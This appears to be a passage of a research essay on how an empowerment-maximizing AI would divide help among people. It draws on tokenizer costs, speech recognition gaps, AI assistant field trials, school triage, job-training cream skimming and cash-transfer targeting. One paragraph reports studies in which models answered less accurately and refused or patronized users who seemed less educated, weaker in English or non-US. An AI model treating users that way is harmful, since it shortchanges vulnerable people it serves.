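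Lacking such means doesn't always lower a person's place in the AI's ranking. If poverty reduces a person's options and their gain from each hour of help in the same proportion, k/a stays the same, and so does their rank. Their rank falls only if the lack of means limits the AI's help more than it limits the rest of their life. A slow phone may do this, since it hardly affects what a farmer can do today but blocks most of what an AI could add.

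Money can work differently from other means. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power in bits might rise in proportion to money if people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. The same grant would then add as many bits for a rich person as for a poor one, and more for anyone living where wages are low. If money instead buys options one at a time, the grant adds more bits for the poorer person. An AI giving away money would need to know which case is closer to the truth, and this probably differs from place to place.

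### How well the AI fits the person

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program, so it depends on how well a model can guess what someone will write next. They took 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by an AI standing in for a human programmer, and cut each solution at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the text that followed, given only the text before the cut. The researchers kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. Predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so a programmer gives up little control by leaving it to the assistant.

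The version tested on people used a threshold of 1/16. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives each successive token a 90% chance, the combined probability stays above 1/16 for 26 tokens. At 70% it does so for 7 tokens, and at 50% for 3. The assistant is therefore likely to help most when people write common code in a common style, and much less when someone uses an obscure programming language or an original method.

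That is an inference, because the user study didn't compare different kinds of programmer. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had been trained, and the other was the same base model without the training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the other's, and participants still accepted only 8.1% of them. Most participants (61%) found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

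*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared people in India and the United States. The study asked 118 people to write four short English texts, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. Indians took 278 seconds per text without suggestions and 180 with them, and Americans took 232 and 161. The time saved didn't differ significantly between the groups, but Indians accepted more suggestions, edited them in more of their texts, and gained less speed from each one they accepted. They therefore gained less per accepted suggestion but not significantly less per person, so the comparison depends on whether the AI is limited in how many suggestions it can make or how many people it can help. Speed is also an incomplete measure of control here, because the suggestions made the Indians' writing more American. The model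 tended to suggest pizza or sushi for favorite foods and Christmas for favorite festivals.

Language affects how much computation help requires, as well as how good the help is, because models do more computation when text contains more tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighboring pair in a large body of text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that English dominates this text, so English words tend to become single tokens while words in many other languages stay split into several. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens that current tokenizers need for the same news articles in English and in 124 translations.

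| Language | Tokens relative to English, best tokenizer | Tokens relative to English, worst tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| Arabic | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| Median translation | 1.69 | 2.15 |
| Hindi | 1.34 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The extra tokens also limit how much text a model can process at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a model with a 128,000-token limit can hold only as much Bengali text as would take 82,000 tokens in English. With two other tokenizers, Bengali needed 4.5 times as many tokens as English.

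Suppose an English speaker and a Hindi speaker each have 16 options, and each hour of computing in English adds 16 more. If the computing time needed for the same help is proportional to the number of tokens, the AI will help only the English speaker at first. It will start helping the Hindi speaker after about 20 minutes with the best tokenizer for Hindi, and after more than three and a half hours with the worst.

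Much of this difference in token counts comes from how tokenizers are designed. Serval trained experimental tokenizers on mixtures of French and English. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the mixture contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Raising the French share to three quarters reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English ones by 3.8%. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's that needs fewer tokens for 161 of 204 languages, and for English too.

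Models also understand some languages less well. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) scores answers by their word overlap with the correct answer. Models averaged 0.456 when the evidence was in English and about 0.078 less when it was in other languages, a drop of roughly a sixth. The drop was smallest for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.062) and largest for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.101), and it was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources.

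Writing in English removes only part of the disadvantage. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate real Chinese chatbot requests into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open-weight models. Spelling mistakes mostly did not carry over into the answers, but thin content, weak organization and limited vocabulary did. Improving a request's content, organization or vocabulary by one point on a four-point scale raised the answer's overall quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Each effect is small, but a person who struggles with English is likely to be weak in several of these ways at once. Some of the loss in quality may also come from meaning that the translation dropped.

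In 2024, models also treated people differently according to who they said they were. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three leading models on factual questions. The answers were less accurate when the user appeared to have little education, weak English or a home outside the United States. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the researchers put a short biography before each question, and the models also refused and patronized these users more often.

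The largest differences are in speech recognition. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. Depending on the set, the average word error rate (the share of words a system gets wrong) was 9 to 26 percentage points higher for the accent the systems handled worst than for standard American or British English. This gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that recognition is also often less accurate for older people, children and speakers of African American English.

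*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested how well eight commercial services transcribe the speech of people with dysarthria, which is weakness or poor control of the muscles used in speaking. The leading services got 1–2% of words wrong for mildly affected speakers, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severely affected speakers. The recordings came from only eight people, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Some people with severe motor impairments can operate a computer only by voice, so working voice control would add a great deal to their empowerment, but a service that gets half their words wrong adds very little.

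### What past help does to the cost of more

An AI that remembers the people it helps should get better at helping them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a text, 12.1% in the second and 15.9% in the last. The researchers think the suggestions improved as the model saw more of the text, although participants may also have become less choosy as they neared the end. If familiarity makes help more effective, a person who happens to get the AI's first hour of help becomes easier to help than an otherwise identical person, and so may get the next hour too.

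Saturation, or diminishing returns, works against this. Suppose the first hour takes someone from k options to k + a. Their second hour adds more bits than a first hour would for an identical newcomer only if what the AI has learned multiplies the number of options it adds per hour by more than

1 + a/k

If a person has 16 options and each hour of help adds 16 more, the AI would have to become twice as effective in a single hour to stay with that person instead of moving on to the newcomer. If the person has 1,600 options and gains 16 per hour, an improvement of just over 1% is enough. Familiarity is therefore most likely to keep an AI helping people who already have many options, because each hour of help barely reduces how much the next hour adds. If every hour adds a fixed number of bits, any improvement is enough.

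Developers can create the same feedback by choosing which users to test their systems on. Metzger and colleagues looked at 61 developers' evaluations on English speech and found that only 12 considered differences in accent. All the developers checked mainstream American English, so they would notice if a new system handled it worse. No developer checked most other accents, and newer systems handled some of them much worse. For people whose first language was Nkore, a language spoken in Uganda, one of Meta's systems had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than that of an earlier OpenAI system.

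Saturation should favor neglected groups here too. *TRIDENT* (2025), which concerns emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites research in which training on Jamaican Patois helped cut a speech recognizer's word error rate from 89% to 30%. By that research's formula, the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power 0.269, so doubling the recordings removes about a sixth of the errors. That lowers the error rate by about 10 percentage points for a group that starts at 60%, but by only 1 point for a group that starts at 6%.

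Speech recognition systems that adapt to one speaker can do much better on dysarthric speech, but Alsayegh and Masood note that collecting enough recordings of that person is often burdensome or impractical.

### Differences that exist only in the AI's records

An AI can measure more control for one person than for another even when the same help gives them equal control. Suppose the help opens up eight new outcomes each for an accountant and a farmer, neither of whom could previously reach any goal on the AI's list. If the list distinguishes all eight of the accountant's outcomes but groups the farmer's into two, the AI records 3 bits for the accountant and 1 for the farmer. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. This avoids collecting data on individuals, but the list would presumably be most detailed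 for the kinds of life that people write about most. They also name the level of detail in the AI's world model as a possible source of faults.

An AI can miss a person's actions as well as their goals. If it records only typed commands, someone who uses a head pointer, or whose daughter types for them, appears to do nothing and so to have no empowerment. Help that relies on the pointer or the daughter then seems useless.

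If the AI counts the movement of the switch as the person's action, rather than the attempt to move it, the calculation leaves out the tremor. The switch then looks perfectly reliable, and the steadier interface seems to add nothing. An AI that looks only one attempt ahead underestimates the control the person already has. A person who can see that the switch went the wrong way and try once more gets the wrong result 4% of the time instead of 20%, and has about 0.76 bits of control instead of 0.28.

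Comparisons of AI systems across languages also have to separate real gaps from measurement artefacts. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks involving apps such as email and calendars, in English and ten other languages. The agents' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English. The researchers attributed 55% of the gap to real failures by the agents, 35% to faulty translations of the tasks, and 10% to the automatic grader. The grader sometimes counted an agent's actions and failed it for a harmless mistake the agent had already corrected, much as a short time horizon penalizes a person who needs a second try at the switch. Developers could audit an AI's estimates of conversion rates in the same way, for example by asking people whether help it rated as worthless really did nothing for them.

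Correcting an artefact of this kind doesn't require a tradeoff between total empowerment and its distribution. An AI that overlooks the farmer's goals is failing to maximize the total, so even someone who cares only about the total should want it fixed. When the difference between people is real, helping the person who gains less does lower the total, so someone who cares only about the total would object. The Hindi speaker's extra tokens are a real difference when the AI divides its hours, but they come from the tokenizer, which the developers can change in the next model.

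## Who gains most from AI assistance in trials and field studies

Several of these differences favor people who are fluent, skilled and well equipped, but in field studies such people have not always gained most when everyone got the same AI tool. The weakest workers gained most in customer support, while people who were already doing well gained most in separate trials of a math tutor and a business adviser. In Tennessee schools, students used an AI tutor so little that it probably made little difference to anyone.

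### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents while a large software company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled became slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

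The likely reason is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. A model trained on many conversations can pick up what skilled agents do differently and suggest it to people who haven't learned it yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because they kept some of their gains during its outages, especially if they had followed its advice closely before. Their English became more fluent too, particularly among international agents, so the assistant helped with a weakness that can make an AI's help less useful.

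Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar tool at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. The tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click. Customers' ratings rose by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the change differed greatly between agents with low and high customer ratings before the trial.

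| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Time taken to identify the problem | Change in customer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | not significant |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 |

Even within one trial, who gained most depends on the measure. The lowest-rated agents gained most in ratings, while agents in the middle gained most in speed of diagnosis.

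The highest-rated agents did worse even though they used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the highest-rated agents' routine. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the highest-rated agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. This explanation is tentative because the experiment randomized access to the assistant, but not how agents switched between chats.

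The differences in ratings may also be exaggerated. Some agents land in the lowest fifth through bad luck and would have improved anyway, while some in the highest fifth would have slipped. Comparing them with agents in the same fifth who had no assistant removes this effect only if the analysis gives each fifth its own trend over time, and Ni and colleagues' main equations use a single trend for everyone. The five changes also average about 0.16 points (counting the insignificant one as zero), four times the overall figure. Either the estimates still include some of this luck, or the fifths contributed very different numbers of ratings. The direction of the differences is easier to trust than their size, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern.

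### Math lessons and business advice

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the math classes to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, and teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards.

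The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the other classes on a later test, after adjusting for starting scores. This is enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large as the estimate.

Students who started with stronger math gained more. If z is a student's starting score in standard deviations above the average, the estimated gain is about

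0.25 + 0.195 · z

A student who started one standard deviation above average therefore gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. On the fitted line, the gain reaches zero at about 1.3 standard deviations below average, although a straight line may fit the weakest students poorly.

Students who began as poor readers gained about as much as better readers, which doesn't support Google's suspicion that reading ability holds weaker students back. Google also suspects that motivation and digital literacy play a part. Eighth graders gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while seventh graders did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in seventh grade, so the estimate for them may be unreliable. Both grades took the same test, so the difference may partly be another sign that students needed to know some math before Gemini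 could help.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of business advice with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. The researchers then surveyed everyone four times over two months and combined revenue and profit into one index.

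The assistant had no clear effect on average. The better-performing half of the businesses improved by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, while the worse-performing half declined by 0.09, or nearly 10%. The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the improvement, whose confidence interval just includes zero. The difference between the two halves is statistically significant. Neither gender nor earlier use of ChatGPT made a detectable difference, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the result.

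The 2024 draft suggested that weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they asked about harder problems. The version later published in a journal, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops that explanation and finds that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where co-author David Holtz teaches, weaker entrepreneurs more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could reduce revenue or raise costs without solving the underlying problem. Stronger entrepreneurs more often picked suggestions that fitted their business. Holtz said that people need expertise as a complement to AI access.

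This resembles the earlier example of a menu too long for someone who often picks the wrong option. An AI that maximized channel capacity could count the assistant as a benefit to both groups, because extra suggestions never lower channel capacity. An AI that maximized goal-attainment power could detect the loss if it had an accurate model of how each entrepreneur chooses.

The weaker entrepreneurs were not especially disadvantaged by national standards. The trial recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the median participant was 26 and had a college degree. It therefore compares more and less successful owners who were already online, and gives little evidence about anyone poorer or less educated.

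### An AI tutor that students seldom asked

People can gain from a tool only if they use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students were behind in math and already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, the sessions used Khan Academy, an online practice program, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software.

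The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy does without the AI tutor. Records from the second year suggest that this was because students made limited use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% of students tried it at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced. They did so in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

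Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach in January 2026 by having its chat window open by default, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. In a companion experiment in the same district, which lasted a single class, they and other colleagues required some students to use an AI tutor after mistakes. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program that students also used little. Students were expected to complete two half-hour sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

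Oreopoulos and Low found only small differences between groups of students, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out large ones. Every student in the trial was behind, so the trial also cannot show whether stronger students would have used the tutor more. Other research they review suggests that advantaged families are more likely to take up optional educational resources, and that weaker students learn less from each hour on Khan Academy. At Alibaba, by contrast, the weakest agents used the assistant most, and its suggestions appeared beside the chat without agents having to ask.

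An AI that estimated conversion rates from past results would probably rate students who never ask for help as expensive to help, though some of them might gain a lot from a human tutor. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per student per year in schools that already staff the sessions. Intensive human tutoring adds 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars. Suppose a tutor costs $3,000 and adds 0.3 standard deviations. The same money would buy the software for 200 students and add 0.06 standard deviations for each, or 12 in total. An AI that maximized the sum of test scores would therefore buy software for every student who could use it before it paid for any tutors.

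### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the tool did and how much it left to the person.

| Study | What the AI provided | What the person still had to do | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Decide whether to send them | Less skilled agents |
| Ni and colleagues | Diagnoses and solutions | Decide whether to send them | Lowest-rated agents, in ratings |
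| Google | Guiding questions, within planned lessons | Work out the answers | Students with stronger math |
| Otis and colleagues | Several suggestions per question | Choose among them and carry them out | More successful entrepreneurs |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Hints on request | Notice a difficulty and ask | No clear difference |

In customer support, the AI supplied the skill that weaker agents lacked. Most problems were of familiar kinds, and at Alibaba standard procedures set what agents could offer. An agent who didn't know the right reply could send the one on the screen, but an agent who already knew it gained little. Users needed some skill of their own to get much from the AI business adviser or math tutor. An entrepreneur had to judge which of several plausible ideas suited the business, with no procedure to follow. A student had to follow a series of questions about fractions or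 angles, which is easier with some grasp of the basics.

Open-ended tasks don't necessarily favor stronger performers, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in professional writing and management consulting in which less skilled people gained most. There the AI could produce much of the finished work, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper had to put its advice into practice. How much of the task the AI completes may matter more than how open-ended the task is. If so, newer AI agents that carry out plans themselves might help weaker entrepreneurs more than GPT-4's advice did, if the agents also choose well among the plans.

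Support from other people might have a similar effect. Holtz mentions some evidence that human coaches can help entrepreneurs who struggle to use AI advice. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned every session, and 69% of students completed at least the 12 hours of use the researchers had requested. Teacher support evidently helped get students to use the tool, which was the main difficulty in Tennessee, but it wasn't enough to give weaker students an equal share of the gains.

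Limits on the measurement scale only partly explain why less skilled agents gained more. An agent who already averages 4.5 out of 5 cannot gain 0.81 points, so a rating scale can make the best agents' gains look small. But their ratings fell, which an upper limit cannot explain. Less skilled agents also gained more in issues resolved per hour, which has no upper limit on its scale. A limit in the work itself is more plausible, because an expert may have little left to improve in handling a simple refund request, while a profitable business has more room to grow.

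These explanations fit the results, but researchers proposed most of them after seeing who had gained. The five studies also differ in country, length and type of outcome, so comparing them cannot separate the possible causes. A trial would have to vary one possible cause at a time, for example by giving some entrepreneurs a list of suggestions and others a single plan with help to carry it out.

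### Grades, output and profit are not empowerment

None of these studies measured how many outcomes a person could reliably choose between. At Alibaba, the assistant did not give agents new solutions or more authority, and customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The higher ratings may reflect more pleasant conversations without an increase in anyone's control.

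AI can improve people's results while leaving them less able to work without it. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. Whether the first group became more empowered depends on whether they would have the AI when they later needed the math. The support agents who kept some of their gains during outages had learned something they could use without the tool.

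Suppose an AI maximizes empowerment and each person's options are proportional to their output or profit. A less skilled support agent who resolved 30% more issues would gain log₂ 1.3, or about 0.38 bits, while the most skilled would gain almost nothing, so the AI would start with the less skilled. Among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, a 15% gain would add 0.20 bits for each of the stronger ones, and a 10% loss would take 0.15 bits from each of the weaker ones. Advising everyone would add an average of about 0.025 bits per person, while advising only the stronger half would add 0.10 bits per person across the whole group, four times as much. The weaker entrepreneurs would also be better off without the advice, but they would get no help unless the AI had something else to offer them.

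In these studies, researchers or managers, not the AI systems, decided who got access, usually at random, and users then decided how much to use the systems. The trials also provided support that an AI would have to count against its budget. In Sierra Leone, each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems, so the results give little indication of how much Gemini would help students without a working tablet.

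These trials also rarely compare disabled and nondisabled people. Google compared students by math, reading, gender, age and grade, but not by disability. In Tennessee, about 27% of the observations came from students in special education because of a disability, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out large differences between groups. None of the five studies tested the kind of help that might most benefit someone with a tremor or severe dysarthria, such as an interface that corrects errors.

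The pattern of gains within a class can also differ from the pattern between countries. Each hour with Gemini added about 0.016 standard deviations in Sierra Leone, while each hour on Khan Academy with Khanmigo added about 0.007 in Tennessee. The comparison is rough because the tests and the ordinary lessons were different. If the figures were comparable, though, an AI that maximized total test scores would give its next hour to students in Sierra Leone, the much poorer country, who were already ahead in math.

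## How schools, job programmes, aid and health services have treated people who cost more to help

Researchers and managers decided who got help in the AI trials, but schools, job centers, charities and health services have to decide for themselves, with fixed budgets and often a number they are expected to raise. None of them has tried to maximize empowerment, but they offer the closest evidence of whom organizations favor when they have a measured target to meet.

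### Schools and the pass mark

Under No Child Left Behind, a US law of 2002, states judged schools by the share of students who passed a test. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an hour of extra teaching adds one point to anyone's score. With 30 hours, a school can bring six students from 55 to 60, or one student from 30 to 60. Both choices add 30 points in total, but the first produces six passes and the second only one. The student at 30 learns as fast as the others and takes more hours to help only because points gained below the pass mark don't count.

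Critics call the neglect of students who seem unlikely to pass "educational triage". Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* opens with a consultant who told teachers to mark some children as hopeless cases and concentrate on those near the passing mark, saying they would give "the biggest return on your investment".

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for triage in Chicago, where the district introduced its own accountability reforms in 1996, before the federal law. For both the district's reforms and the federal law, they compared students tested afterward with similar students tested before. Both raised reading and math scores noticeably for students in the middle of the range, but not for those who had started furthest behind. The pass mark differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers had shifted their attention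 toward students near the current mark.

Other researchers have found little or no triage. Viadero (2007), in *Study Finds No ‘Educational Triage’ Driven by NCLB*, reported evidence against triage from Matthew Springer's analysis of three years of scores from 300,000 students in one western state. Ballou and Springer (2017), in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, compared math scores in a grade before and after its results began to count, which was possible because states phased in the law grade by grade. They generally found no evidence that students near the pass mark gained at the expense of much weaker ones, and only inconsistent signs that the strongest students did worse.

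The height of the pass mark may explain part of the disagreement. If nearly everyone can pass, few students are too far behind to be worth a school's effort. Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, tested this in North Carolina, which made its math standard much harder in 2006. The share of students who met the standard fell from 89% to 64%. Using records of about 500,000 students, Lauen and Gaddis found that missing a federal target raised a school's later math scores more under the harder standard than under the old one. They estimated the difference at 0.22 standard deviations for students near grade level, about 0.15 for those well below it and about 0.11 for those well above. In reading, where the standard rose in 2008, the difference between students well below grade level and those near it was too small to distinguish from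 chance.

The weakest students in North Carolina therefore seem to have gained from the pressure on their schools, though less than their classmates did. Triage is probably a real response to a high pass mark, but schools' other motives evidently limit it. An AI could face a similar incentive under goal-attainment power if its list of goals included passing an exam but not making progress toward passing.

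### Job training and easy cases

A pass mark rewards improvement for at least some people, but the US government's main job training program of the 1980s and 1990s rewarded good results whether or not the program had caused them. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, more than 600 local centers trained disadvantaged people, and the law required them to serve those who could benefit from training and needed it most. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that the people who need training most may not be those who could benefit from it.

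States measured each center by how many of its trainees had jobs, and at what wages, when they left the program or 13 weeks later. A center that did well could get a bonus of up to 20–30% of its regular budget. One applicant might earn $12 an hour without training and $13 with it, while another might go from $6 to $9. Training the second raises hourly pay by three times as much, but enrolling the first gives the center a higher average wage. Choosing applicants for their likely results, instead of for what training would add, is called cream skimming. States could adjust their targets for the kinds of people a center served, which should have weakened the incentive to cream skim.

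Some evidence suggests that centers did select this way. Heckman and colleagues describe a Tennessee study which estimated that the share of trainees placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had enrolled at random. That difference also reflects who chose to apply, and many of the least educated people had never heard of the program. Research at four other centers therefore followed people through each stage. Among accepted applicants, those who were Black, poorer, without a high school education or without recent work were still less likely to enroll. Staff have the most influence at this stage, though some applicants may have dropped out for their own reasons.

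At a center in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers instead preferred the least employable applicants, according to *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996), which used data on everyone who applied there over two years. The bonus may even have counteracted the staff's wish to help the neediest. Caseworkers tended only weakly to choose the people who would gain most. This was one center among hundreds, but it shows that a financial target doesn't always determine what people do.

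Heckman and colleagues then asked how much the total benefit depended on whom the centers chose. They used an experiment at 16 centers that had randomly given some accepted applicants access to training and refused it to others for 18 months. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, so the researchers assumed that training didn't change how people ranked by earnings, and compared the two groups at each rank.

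Among women, training added nothing for the bottom fifth, who had no earnings over the 18 months either way. It added about the same modest amount at every rank from there to the 90th percentile. Among men, the gains were roughly equal from the 10th percentile to the middle. A center that passed over moderately poor applicants for better-off ones would therefore have gained almost no efficiency, but one that served only the bottom fifth of women would have been much less efficient. When Heckman and colleagues compared people by characteristics such as schooling and welfare receipt, they found few clear differences in gains, although the estimates were imprecise. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) similarly concluded in a later book chapter that if cream skimming affects efficiency at all, it may bring a small gain.

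The official measures were also poor guides to what training had achieved. Heckman and colleagues sorted trainees into 43 overlapping groups and checked whether groups with better measured results had gained more from the program. In one comparison, wages at the end of training explained only about 3% of the variation in earnings gains over 18 months. Many of the relationships between measured results and gains were negative. Good training can lead someone to study further, which lowers their earnings for a while and raises them later. An AI that measured people's control soon after helping them would undervalue help that takes time to pay off.

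### Cash for the poorest, or for those who gain most

Aid programs usually look for the poorest households, which is the opposite of cream skimming. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether those households also gain most, using data on 4,749 eligible households from a randomized trial of cash transfers in rural Kenya. They used a machine learning method to predict, from each household's characteristics before the trial, how poor it would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most.

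| | Poorest half | Half that gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the transfer | 55 | 100 |
| Gain in consumption from the transfer | 100 | 164 |

(Each row has its own scale, and a household can belong to both halves.)

Larger households gained more from the money and were less poor without it. Households headed by middle-aged people tended to gain most, while those headed by the young or the old were more often poor. Households that had recently applied for a loan also gained more, which suggests that some had opportunities they couldn't otherwise afford to take. The poorest may have lacked the land, skills or customers they needed to gain as much from the money.

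An AI that maximized total consumption would choose the half that gains most. If people's options were proportional to their consumption, an AI that added up bits would compare gains relative to what people already had, and the choice would be much closer. Ignoring household size, the poorest half's average relative gain is about 11% larger. But averages over such broad groups can mislead. Haushofer and colleagues compared individual households, using a range of formulas that give extra weight to poorer people's gains, including one that does so about as strongly as a logarithm. In every case they considered for the main financial outcomes, the best plan included at least as many of the households that gain most as of the poorest.

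In the journal version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) add the caveat that giving cash only to the poorest isn't attractive by standard measures of welfare unless the person deciding has an extreme preference for redistribution. The result also comes from one program in one region, and every household in the analysis was poor enough to qualify for aid. Haushofer and colleagues cite research on cash transfers in Niger that compared methods of choosing recipients and found no such trade-off.

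The choice of outcome also mattered. The poorest seemed to gain more on an index of food security. But the index seems to measure food per person, and every household received the same amount, however many people it had to feed. When the researchers looked at a household's total spending on food, the trade-off between helping the poorest and achieving the largest gains returned. An AI that counts empowerment by household could likewise rank families differently from one that counts it by person.

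Simpler prediction methods selected somewhat poorer households, largely because they overestimated how much those households would gain. Errors in estimating conversion rates can thus favor the worst off as well as harm them, and correcting these errors may move help away from them.

Haushofer and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict by giving cash to those who can use it best, while other programs remove whatever limits the poorest households' gains. This is possible only if someone is willing to pay for both.

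### Service calls for mothers in India

Since 2022, an AI system has allocated help in a health program run by the Indian nonprofit ARMMAN. The program sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them to offer encouragement and sort out problems. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that about 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any time, but the staff can make only 1,000 calls a week, and each mother gets at most one call.

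Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that chooses which mothers to call. It counts a mother as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses details such as her age, education, income, language and phone ownership to predict how likely she is to be engaged the next week, with and without a call, depending on whether she is engaged now.

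SAHELI uses these chances to compute a priority score for each mother, called the Whittle index. If the program received a reward each time it left a mother uncalled, her index would be the smallest reward that made calling and not calling her equally good. Each week, the program calls the mothers with the highest scores.

In a simple case, the index equals the number of extra weeks of listening that a call would produce. Take a mother who isn't listening now, and assume that a call would make no difference once she was. Let u be her chance of listening next week without a call, c her chance with one, and s the chance that she continues from one week to the next once she is listening. If later weeks count as much as earlier ones,

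extra weeks = (c − u) / (1 − s + u)

The numerator is the immediate effect of the call. If she tends to keep listening once she starts and wouldn't have started by herself, the denominator is small and the result is large.

| Mother | Listens next week without a call | Listens next week with a call | Continues once listening | Extra weeks from a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 40% | 90% | 1.5 |
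| Bina | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Chitra | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.14 |

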